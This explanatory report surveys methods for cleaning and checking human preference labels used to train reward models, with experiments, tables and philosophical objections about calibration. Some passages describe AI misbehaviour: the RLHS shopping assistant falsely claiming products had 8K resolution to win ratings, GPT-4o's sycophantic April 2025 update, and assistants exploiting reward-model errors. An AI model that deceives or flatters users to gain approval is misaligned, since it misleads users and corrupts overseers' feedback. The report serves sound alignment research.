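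Removing labels that reward models mark as suspect can catch scattered errors, but it can make a shared bias worse. If raters chose A over the better answer, B, 62% of the time because they liked its confident tone, reward models trained on many such pairs would learn to score A higher. They would then mark the 38% of labels that favour B as suspect, and removing those would leave only labels that favour the worse answer.

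In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) chose eight reward models that others had trained and that had high scores on RewardBench. They applied them to Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. All eight models agreed with the human choice on 37% of pairs, and all eight disagreed with it on 7.11%. In one pair where all eight disagreed, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater had preferred a reply that suggests asking the dog to one that suggests a bed or toys.

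Three people then re-examined 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement, and were allowed to say that both answers were good or both were bad. Where no reward model supported the original choice and these people also rejected it, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the cases to mislabelling. Many other labels were doubtful because both answers were harmful or irrelevant, the question was a matter of taste, or people applied different standards.

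Yeh and colleagues therefore treated different groups differently:

- They flipped every label that no reward model supported.
- They removed harmlessness pairs on which only one to three reward models agreed with the label, because both answers were often bad. These made up about 31% of the harmlessness data and, by calculation, 8% of the whole dataset.
- They kept the other disputed pairs, which might reflect real differences between people.

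This is a sensible attempt to match the treatment to the cause, but it guesses the cause from reward-model votes. Flipping a whole group will reverse some labels that were correct. GPT-4o judged the model trained on the cleaned data, HH-Clean, at least as good as the original on 77 of 100 prompts. That counts ties as successes, so equally good models would score above 50% (60% if, for example, 20% of comparisons were ties).

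### Removing labels or flipping them

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, by DPO on each version of the data. A reward model that had played no part in the cleaning then scored the answers. These are the average scores for the main methods:

| Method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2-Preference |
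|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of six reward models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip those labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Flip those labels | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Remove labels with the lowest score gaps | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Flip those labels | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |

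Removing the labels that most reward models rejected gave the highest average score on all four datasets. Flipping those labels did worse than no cleaning on three of them. The gains from removal were smallest on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, and on HelpSteer2-Preference, whose creators had already dropped disputed pairs. The number of labels removed depends on how many a majority of the models reject, which was about 26% of Anthropic's labels in the earlier test with eight reward models.

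Yeh and Li read 50 of the rejected pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference to see why flipping failed. Many prompts were poor. Examples included a bare greeting, a vague question, and a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The answers were usually generic or invented, so swapping winner and loser couldn't turn such a pair into a good example. Some rejected labels had also been correct before flipping.

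Yeh and Li also removed only the labels that all six reward models rejected, which should be the ones most likely to be wrong. On PKU-SafeRLHF, this lowered the average score from 6.32 to 3.27. Removing the larger set that a majority rejected, which includes all of those labels, raised it from 6.32 to 8.48. This difference is hard to explain. The table gives no margins of error, so differences of a few tenths of a point elsewhere in it may not mean much.

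With Llama 3 8B, majority-vote removal did better than no cleaning in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. With four other base models, it did better in 11 of 16 cases.

### Selecting pairs by score gap

One way to filter preference data by score gap is to keep only pairs whose answers are far apart in quality, whichever answer the rater chose. Gao and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each gap into a confidence level and dropped pairs below a threshold. An 80% threshold, which requires a gap of about 1.4, removed more than half the data. Models trained on the remaining pairs still improved when mistakes were concentrated among close pairs, because the filter removed a larger share of the wrong labels than of the right ones.

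The filter did not help against random flips, because these are just as common among pairs that are far apart as among close pairs. A threshold of 99% left too little data and made performance worse for every type of mistake. The method also drops close calls, which may be especially informative.

The other filter also uses the rater's choice, removing the labels that the predicted gap most strongly contradicts. Yeh and Li removed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of each dataset with it. After also testing a second filter, they concluded that removing 20–30% worked best. Their results support this only loosely. By average score, removing the labels with the lowest gaps beat no cleaning in only six of the 16 tests, and on UltraFeedback every further 10% removed worsened the score.

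GPT-4o's verdicts on the same 16 tests were much more favourable. In 15 of them, it judged the model trained on filtered data at least as good as the original more than half the time. Ties may explain part of the difference. The figures for removal by score gap in the table above are also biased in that method's favour, because Yeh and Li chose the best of the four percentages for each dataset after seeing the results.

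### Relabelling with a better judge

A developer can also have a stronger judge relabel the pairs. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare each pair in Anthropic's dataset four times, without using the original label. Their cleaned version, CHH-RLHF, keeps pairs on which at least three of the four verdicts matched, whether or not GPT-4 agreed with the human rater. It excludes pairs on which the verdicts split two to two, pairs whose preferred answer was toxic, and pairs with identical or empty answers.

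Agreement among four verdicts from one model is a weak check. A model that chose at random would still give at least three matching verdicts on 62.5% of pairs, and one with a consistent bias toward confident answers would do so almost every time.

Liu, Yi and colleagues used the cleaned data to test reward models and found that some widely used ones did little better than guessing. They also trained assistants with four reward models of similar size, whose accuracy on the mixed test set ranged from 46% to 78%. The more accurate the reward model, the higher the assistant scored. This result supports testing a reward model before using it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning, because the four reward models differed in other ways.

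*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined human and AI relabelling on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. People first labelled a small set under a strict protocol that required them to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using some of the human-checked examples as references. The researchers trained a reward model on the results, looked for pairs like the ones it got wrong, and repeated the process eight times, accumulating about a million pairs.

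The second stage was automated and covered tens of millions of pairs. The researchers kept a pair if its label matched the ranking from the best reward model so far, and sent the rest to language models. They also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs. A further filter kept only pairs whose label matched this model's ranking and the ranking from either the language models or the best reward model.

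In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the starting reward model, while adding cleaned pairs did. The researchers then flipped the labels on discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data. This raised the average accuracy of their best 8-billion-parameter reward model on seven benchmarks from 85.8% to 88.6%.

Flipping labels worked here, although it usually failed for Yeh and Li. One possible reason is that a reward model only has to learn which of two answers is worse, so it can learn from a pair of bad ones. Yeh and Li instead trained an assistant, and began by having it imitate the chosen answers. If both answers are bad, flipping the label just gives the assistant a different bad answer to copy. Another possible reason is that the Skywork labels drew on careful human checking. Neither study tested these explanations.

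In the most useful experiment in the Skywork project, the same raters labelled three similar sets of pairs, using a different method for each, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set. The starting reward model averaged 71.0% on the benchmarks.

| What raters had | Average accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4% | 0.4 points |
| Also notes on the type of task and how to judge it | 72.1% | 1.1 points |
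| The full protocol, including search engines and AI tools | 74.2% | 3.2 points |

Before this relabelling, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be due to chance. The third gain is much harder to dismiss as chance, and is fairly direct evidence that labels from raters who can look things up train a better reward model. Some of the gain may have come from the AI assistants that raters were allowed to consult, but in a separate test, cleaning the data with language models alone added only 0.1 points.

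The raters had the information before they judged, so the developer didn't have to guess what an informed rater would have said. Informing raters is more expensive than cleaning the labels automatically. Yeh and Li estimate that GPT-4o could check all of Anthropic's roughly 160,000 training pairs for about $350.

### When the cleaner and the examiner share mistakes

Automatic cleaning is circular if the model that finds wrong labels has learned the raters' mistakes, or if the test set contains the same mistakes. A reward model trained on the cleaned labels can then score higher because it matches the test set's biases more closely.

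Changes to the test set could explain much of the accuracy gain from HH-Clean. Yeh and colleagues report that a model trained on the original data predicted 72% of the labels in the original test set, while one trained on HH-Clean predicted 83% in the cleaned test set. Suppose the cleaning flipped 7% of test labels and removed 8%, as it did across the dataset. If the original model had been right on half of the removed pairs and had predicted the reward models' labels for the flipped ones, its accuracy would rise from 72% to about 82% without any retraining. The test changes probably had a smaller effect than this, but the two percentages can't show how much the model improved.

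The hard chat questions in RewardBench provide more direct evidence, because some have human labels and others have GPT-4 labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares its best reward model with an earlier one from Skywork, whose training data apparently included GPT-4's judgements. The Skywork model led by at most 2.2 percentage points on the three groups of questions with human labels, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the three with GPT-4 labels. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have thought the Skywork model was much better at judging chat.

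Yeh and Li used GPT-4o, with the same prompt, both to clean the data and to judge the results, which makes any success from cleaning with GPT-4o hard to interpret. Even so, when GPT-4o had removed the labels it rejected, it judged the resulting model to be at least as good as the original in only 49% of comparisons on Anthropic's data and 47% on HelpSteer2-Preference.

Using several reward models helps only if they make different mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Six votes from such models may amount to far fewer than six independent votes. Yeh and Li checked their main results with two more reward models, and majority-vote removal again scored highest in most cases. However, one of the two came from the same family as a model that had voted on the labels.

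Gao and colleagues' filter was even more closely tied to the test, because the same large reward model supplied the original labels, the confidence levels used for filtering and the final scores. This is reasonable for a simulation, since it shows what filtering can do when the true preferences are known. A developer with real data has no such reward model and should expect a smaller gain.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that nobody knows which labels in their datasets are wrong. They could therefore measure whether cleaning improved a model's scores, but not how many mistakes it caught or how many good labels it removed. They suggest building a dataset in which people have verified some of the labels. For questions like the one about the dose, a developer could check samples of both rejected and accepted labels against package leaflets.

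### Gains on questions with right answers

Most of these gains were measured by what a person or an AI judge prefers. A model could score higher by becoming more accurate or by learning a style the judge likes. Questions with known answers can help separate the two.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that their main 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 77.3% on a benchmark of human preferences, compared with 62.2% for a previous Skywork model of the same size. On a companion benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, their model scored 83.4% and the earlier one 62.5%. The improvement was larger on the second benchmark, where answers could be checked, which fits a protocol that made raters check facts and code. But the two models differ in far more than the cleaning of their data. In a narrower comparison, adding flipped labels raised the preference score by 2.5 points and the correctness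 score by 3.8.

The scaled loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* had a less even effect. It raised scores on hard chat questions from 80.3% to 83.5% and on safety from 90.5% to 93.2%, but lowered them on mathematics and code from 97.9% to 96.0%. A higher average can therefore hide a decline on the questions that are easiest to check. When the researchers instead started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness, the scaled loss also beat the ordinary one on mathematics and code, scoring 96.7% against 95.4%.

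These figures measure how well reward models choose between finished answers. An assistant trained on a better reward model may still learn to exploit that model's remaining mistakes, so developers also need to test the assistant's own answers for accuracy.

### Filtering raters who contradict themselves

None of Yeh and Li's 13 methods checks whether a rater would make the same choice again. Reward models can identify labels that don't fit the general pattern, but they would reject the choices of a rater who consistently holds an unusual view and might accept those of a rater who switches at random between two good answers.

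Ghafouri and colleagues simulated a filter based on raters' consistency and reported that it reversed 18.6% of verdicts on harm, but they left open whether such a filter would produce a better reward model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped slight preferences, which its participants had repeated somewhat less often than strong ones. Because this filter selects by strength rather than consistency, it would keep a strong preference that the rater later reversed.

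A proper test would have to account for the effect of having less data. On Anthropic's dataset, Yeh and Li kept only the 6,000 prompts that a tagging system rated most complex, without checking whether the labels were right. This raised the average score from 6.00 to 6.72, a bigger gain than from removing the labels that GPT-4o rejected. To test whether consistency matters, a developer could ask every rater some questions twice, drop the judgements of those who often contradict themselves, and train a model on the rest. She could then train a second model after dropping the same number of judgements at random, and compare the two using new raters for questions of taste and known answers for questions of fact.

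## Checks against answers that do not come from raters

A model trained on cleaned judgements may only have become better at pleasing the people or models that test it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who supplied its training data. High ratings from that group would show that the model has learned what its members reward, without showing whether they reward the right things.

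A developer can check a rater's judgements against the developer's own answers, an expert's verdict, a provable answer or a later outcome, listed here roughly from most to least dependent on opinion. Developers need raters because they can't check every judgement this way, so the checks are useful only if a rater who passes them can also be trusted on questions that nobody can check.

### The developer's own answers

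A gold label is an answer that someone other than the rater has fixed in advance. Ouyang and colleagues used such answers to choose the raters who trained InstructGPT. The researchers marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political, and measured how often each candidate's labels matched their own. They also compared candidates' rankings of AI answers with theirs. Both tests had a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

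Every part of the screening except that last question measured how closely a candidate agreed with the researchers. A candidate who disagreed with them about whether a joke was offensive lost marks even if most of the people the joke was about would have agreed with her. This is a reasonable test for raters who are only meant to apply the researchers' judgement to more cases, but it can't show that the researchers are right.

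Screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that the researchers hired without screening agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening didn't obviously make raters agree more. The groups may have judged different material, so these figures don't show that screening lowered agreement either.

Researchers don't always agree among themselves either. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project on summaries, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time, which was also how often researchers agreed with each other. Taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. It would have risen to about 81% if raters had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another and equally often on every pair of summaries. It probably rose less because several raters tended to disagree with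 the researchers on the same pairs.

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build language models, found no further information about how OpenAI selected raters for GPT-4 and later work.

### Hidden test questions

Many projects mix test items into a rater's ordinary work. The simplest items are instructions to select a particular option. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three of these in every bundle of 30 posts, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the three. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase were attention tests, and the researchers removed more than 350 raters who failed multiple quality or performance checks.

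Attention checks show whether raters are reading, but not whether they judge well. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), one rater passed the checks but barely agreed with the others about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively (average kappa of 0.13).

Passing a check may not even show that a person did the reading. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a check designed to be easy, while two AI models passed it. A rater who pastes her work into a chatbot could therefore do better than one who skims it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text. Measures such as disabling copy and paste reduce this use but don't eliminate it.

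Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend test questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. They find candidates by choosing the pairs with a reward model's most confident predictions, and suggest having experts check them. On most of the six datasets, more than 90% of the most confident tenth of predictions matched the human label.

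The researchers tested the idea on 90 raters. Raters who answered all the golden questions correctly were more accurate on the other items than raters who missed at least one. This gap was larger for golden questions that looked like ordinary work than for items that told the rater what to select. Passing can therefore predict a rater's accuracy on other items of the same kind, although the researchers presumably measured accuracy against the dataset's existing labels.

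The method is weaker against mistakes that raters share, because the reward model may have learned them too. If the model is most certain about a pair in which it prefers a confident answer that gives the wrong dose, a developer who used that pair as a golden question would fail the rater who looked up the dose and chose the other answer.

Gold labels can also contain ordinary mistakes. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) cites research that found an average of 3.3% labelling errors in widely used AI datasets. At that rate, a set of 30 golden questions would have a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong answer, so a developer who demanded a perfect score would often reject her best raters.

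Raters also adapt to the test. In the mathematical model that Liu, Cai and colleagues use, a rater earns a bonus for passing and decides how much effort to make. More golden questions make the result more predictable, so she can aim closer to the pass mark and save effort. As a result, the variance of the test's outcome shrinks only in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 divides it by only about 2.4. If the rater's effort were fixed, the variance would fall exponentially. They recommend using between a few tens of questions and about a hundred.

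### Expert verdicts

A developer who doesn't know the maximum dose can ask a pharmacist to judge the two answers, then compare the rater's choice with the pharmacist's. This tests whether the rater agrees with the profession, which is useful where the profession has reliable knowledge. But pharmacists may value caution more than most users do. A rater who knows that B has the right figure but finds its warnings too long could choose A and fail the check because of a difference in taste.

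Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out how much such a comparison reveals. They assume that a rater judges a share η of her items carefully and guesses on the rest. If a careful rater would pick A with probability p, and the expert picks it with probability p_e, then

$$P(\text{rater and expert agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

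If A is clearly better, and a careful rater and an expert each choose it with probability 1, they always agree, while a rater who guesses agrees with the expert half the time. If the careful rater and the expert each choose A with probability 0.6, they agree 52% of the time, and the guesser still agrees with the expert 50% of the time. Expert checks therefore distinguish careful raters from guessers well on easy questions but hardly at all on close calls.

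The formula also shows that careful raters can agree with the pharmacist less often than guessers do if they share a false belief. Suppose 70% of careful raters would pick A, which gives the wrong dose, while the pharmacist always picks B. Careful raters then agree with the pharmacist 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessers. The check correctly shows that the careful raters' labels are worse, but a developer who assumes a low score means laziness will drop raters whose error the leaflet would have corrected.

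Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many items an expert would have to review to tell good raters from poor ones. For three of four datasets, the number was 100 to 500 items per rater, even under assumptions that favoured the expert. They argue that if a rater makes 1,000 judgements a week, the developer might as well pay the expert to do the rating, and would then need a way to assess the expert. They propose asking raters some questions twice instead, which costs less but misses mistakes that a rater makes both times.

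An AI model can stand in for the expert. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a language model redid the work of 44 annotator accounts, which had matched phrases in car adverts to standard features. The researchers had planned to flag any account that agreed poorly with both the model and other people, but this rule flagged none because few items had more than one human label. They instead removed two accounts based on poor agreement with the model alone. A manual review confirmed that both had misread the task, for example by linking "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The two had produced only 30 of the 5,440 records, so removing them barely changed overall agreement.

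That is a good use of an AI reference, because anyone who reads the records can see the mistake. An AI reference is less useful for subtle judgements. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models' agreement with human coders closely followed the coders' agreement with each other, while 165 crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. A model that behaves so much like a human coder can replace one cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes.

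### Provable answers

Checking answers in mathematics and programming depends much less on opinion. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses such checks in its benchmark for reward models, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part of PPE contains 16,038 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous AI answers. The other tests correctness with questions from five existing benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and following precise instructions.

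For the correctness part, four language models each wrote 32 answers to every question they received. A program marked each answer right or wrong, for instance by running code against tests. The researchers dropped questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, and most of those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers, partly because a model can guess the right option in a multiple-choice question after nonsensical reasoning. This left 2,555 questions and 81,760 answers.

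The simplest score is how often a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one by the same language model. Guessing would give 50%. These are some of the results from 2024, with a baseline that judges by verbosity in the last row:

| Reward model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Science | Code | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
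| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62% | 68% | 55% | 74% | 62% | 64% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67% | 73% | 55% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 48% | 50% | 48% | 31% | 52% | 46% |

A reward model can do well in one subject and badly in another. InternLM2-7B-Reward did well on mathematics but worse than chance on code. Newer models score much higher overall, with Skywork's main model reaching 83.4% on this part of PPE in 2025. *S2J* (2025) still lists PPE among four widely recognised benchmarks for reward models.

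A harder test has the reward model score up to 32 answers and select the highest-scoring one. If 30% of the answers are right, a perfect judge given eight answers would find a correct one 94% of the time, while a random choice would be right 30% of the time. A larger selection contains more correct answers but also more wrong ones that the reward model scores highly. On the programming questions, many reward models picked worse answers as the selection grew, much as an assistant in training can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

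Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's PPE scores predict the quality of an assistant trained with it. They used nine reward models to train copies of the same language model, and Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the results. Accuracy on the human comparisons predicted these votes better than accuracy on the correctness questions did. The researchers explain that correctness and human preference "do not necessarily align". But the votes came from the same website as the human comparisons, which gave those comparisons an advantage. When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, the human comparisons predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness questions predicted them as well as before.

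*RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' scores on its benchmark with how well the assistants they trained did on nine standard tests. Very poor reward models produced poor assistants, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similar results. Once a reward model is reasonably accurate, a better score on finished answers may make little difference to training.

A developer could give the same pairs of correct and incorrect answers to raters. A rater who reliably finds the faulty program can probably judge similar programs that have no tests, though the students in Wen and colleagues' study, who were experienced programmers, missed faults that their own tests didn't reveal. Her score on programs is little evidence that she knows a drug's maximum dose, and no evidence that she judges fairness well.

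### Outcomes

Some advice can only be judged by what happens after someone follows it. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the judge learns the outcome before giving feedback. In its main example, an assistant advises a shopper who needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features of three products, but the shopper can't. She scores 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her purchase lacks the feature. Otherwise, her score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scores 0.8.

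If the shopper rates the assistant before her purchase arrives, she has to predict how well it will turn out, so the assistant can improve its rating by making her too optimistic. With hindsight feedback, a language model simulates what she buys and what she discovers about it, and she rates the assistant afterwards. The simulation can leave out what the assistant claimed about the product, so false claims don't improve the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

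A language model played the shopper throughout training. When it gave feedback immediately, its satisfaction rose during training, but its purchases got worse. One trained assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the shopper gave feedback in hindsight, both its satisfaction and its purchases improved.

The researchers then had 200 people use the trained assistants:

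| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned what they had bought, so their first ratings did not show which one was better. Their satisfaction with the two differed greatly afterwards, but the experiment used only ten scenarios, with replies prepared in advance. People tested the assistants but didn't supply the feedback that trained them, so it is still unknown whether hindsight would improve human feedback as much.

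The outcome was also unusually clear, since the researchers already knew which products had the feature. Outcomes in real life depend partly on luck. Suppose answer A's dose seriously harmed one user in 1,000. A developer who followed 1,000 people who took it would have a 37% chance of seeing no serious harm, and might conclude that the dose was safe. Outcomes also take time to collect, so developers often settle for users' immediate ratings. OpenAI partly relied on such ratings for a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

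There is some evidence that the benefits of hindsight feedback extend beyond shopping, the only task the assistants were trained on. On a separate test of how well models avoid making things up, the average score was 0.50 after hindsight training, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.44 before either kind of training. These questions had known answers too, so the result doesn't show that the benefits extend to questions without them.

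### Sandwiching

Researchers can study this problem by withholding known answers from the people who supervise a model. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a kind of experiment called sandwiching. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more about a subject than they do but less than experts do. They can use any help except from the experts, who grade the results at the end. If a form of help brings non-experts close to the experts' standard, developers have some reason to use it on questions that no expert can answer.

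Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People answered difficult exam questions, and questions about passages they had too little time to read, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. With its help, they did better than either they or the assistant did alone.

Several later experiments used a similar approach to test ways of helping raters, but their results are less encouraging. For example, web quotations helped Jain and colleagues' raters at first but not in a later round. If a method can stop helping between two rounds of the same task, developers should be cautious about assuming that it will help with a different one.

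A sandwiching experiment can test whether success on easy questions carries over to harder ones, if someone knows the answers to both. A developer could find which form of help works best on school-level chemistry questions, then check whether it also works best on graduate-level ones. Applying the result to questions that nobody can answer requires assuming that they differ from the hardest tested questions only in difficulty.

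Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, doubt that this assumption holds in ethics. Most people agree that an unconscious adult should have painful emergency surgery if it will very probably save his life. It is much less clear whether a child should go through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life. The second case is hard partly because people don't know whether the trade-off they accept in the first still applies. Even if a rater judged every easy case correctly, that could be no evidence of how she would judge the hard one.

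### The calibration objection

The philosopher Robert Cummins made a more basic objection in *Reflection on Reflective Equilibrium* (1998). When Galileo saw mountains on the moon through his telescope, sceptics could ask whether the telescope had produced them. He could answer by pointing it at a distant object on Earth and then looking at the object up close. Calibrating an instrument this way requires independent access to what it measures.

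Cummins argued that philosophers have no independent access to the things they use intuition to study. If someone doubts an intuition that an act is unjust, philosophers can compare it with other intuitions or with a theory, but they built the theory from intuitions. If they had another way to find out which acts are unjust, they wouldn't need the intuition.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues compare lung-cancer scans with ethical decisions to show how much it matters to have answers that do not come from raters. AI systems have learned to detect lung cancer better than radiologists because their training included early scans of cancers that radiologists had missed and doctors later confirmed. Meier and colleagues, however, propose a system that would learn from the verdicts of hospital ethics committees. At best, it would match the committees, because nothing in its training data shows when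 they were wrong.

We can find out later that a transplanted kidney failed, but no later event can establish that the committee should have given more weight to the chance of success than to time on the waiting list. We also can't use later events to check a rater's judgement about which of two answers on kidney allocation is fairer.

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test AI systems' moral judgement and found that 52 of them (75%) compared the system's answers with a reference, such as the judgements of crowdworkers or experts. They object that there is often no single correct answer to use, because reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions. LaCroix and Luccioni go further and argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. In their view, researchers who build one assume without argument that objective moral facts exist.

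### Replies to the objection

Ernest Sosa and other philosophers reply that Cummins's standard is too strict. People can check their eyesight and memory only by using their senses and memory again, so requiring fully independent calibration would rule those out too. This is a good reason not to dismiss moral judgement altogether, but it doesn't help a developer decide which of two raters to trust.

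Partial calibration, which tests raters only on the facts, is more useful. A judgement about fairness usually depends on facts, such as how long each patient is likely to live after a transplant. A developer can check whether the rater has these right, and drop or correct judgements that rest on a false belief. But two raters who both know the facts may still weigh them differently, and their knowledge of the facts doesn't show whose weighting is better.

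Developers can also look for known signs of distortion, because an instrument is faulty if its reading changes with something irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest testing whether moral intuitions survive irrelevant changes in wording before relying on them. Such tests can even limit how accurate a rater could be. Suppose she judges every case twice, with the two patients in a different order each time, and reverses her verdict on a share s of the cases. If each case has one right answer, she must be wrong once in every reversed case, so

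$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

If a rater reverses 30% of her verdicts when an irrelevant detail changes, she can be right at most 85% of the time, because one verdict in each reversed pair must be wrong. The test can't detect a rater who is consistently wrong. It also works only if people agree on which details are irrelevant. They can easily agree that the order of the patients is irrelevant, but not on whether a patient's heavy drinking is.

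The most ambitious reply is that if people with different interests, cultures and moral theories reach the same verdict, they may all be responding to something real. This inference works only if they don't share a bias. People everywhere may favour their own group, for example, and their agreement wouldn't make that fair. Agreement is more convincing when the verdict goes against people's own interests.

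Convergence between independent starting points is also most common where developers need it least. LaCroix and Luccioni note that competing moral theories often recommend the same act. But philosophers use dilemmas to show where the theories conflict. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wouldn't push someone in front of it to save the same five. A theory that considers only consequences treats the two cases alike, while a Kantian theory forbids the push, so convergence can't settle the matter.

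The replies therefore succeed for different kinds of judgement:

| Judgement | Reply that works | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer gives the right dose | Partial calibration, by looking up the figure | Very little |
| Whether a program works | Partial calibration, by running tests | Faults the tests don't cover |
| Whether gratuitous cruelty is wrong | Convergence | A bias that everyone shares |
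| Which patient should get a kidney, in a close case | Signs of distortion, and partial calibration on the facts | How to weigh the patients' claims |
| Whether B's warning is worth the extra words | Signs of distortion | Which taste to follow |

For the last two, a developer can sometimes ask a different question whose answer she can check. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because this forces researchers to say whose values they mean. A developer can't check whether a rater is right about who deserves a kidney. But if she asks the rater what most patients on the waiting list would consider fair, she can survey the patients and compare. She can likewise ask users whether they found B's warning helpful. The survey results are still opinions, but they are the opinions the rater was asked to predict. They don't show whether the patients' view is fair.

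## Evidence from deployed assistants

Developers of deployed assistants can collect ratings directly from users. Users know what they meant by a request, which a hired rater has to guess. But they usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it, before they know whether it helped. In 2025 OpenAI gave such ratings more influence over ChatGPT and withdrew the resulting model within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

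On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

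OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

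A simple example shows how a modest change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the honest one. If w is the weight on the thumbs signal, the honest answer's overall lead is

$$(1-w) \times 1 - w \times 1.5 = 1 - 2.5w$$

The lead disappears at a weight of 0.4. If the starting odds are equal and β is 0.2, as in the dose question, an ideally trained assistant would choose the flattering answer 22% of the time at a weight of 0.3 and 78% at 0.5. OpenAI's accounts don't include the real weights.

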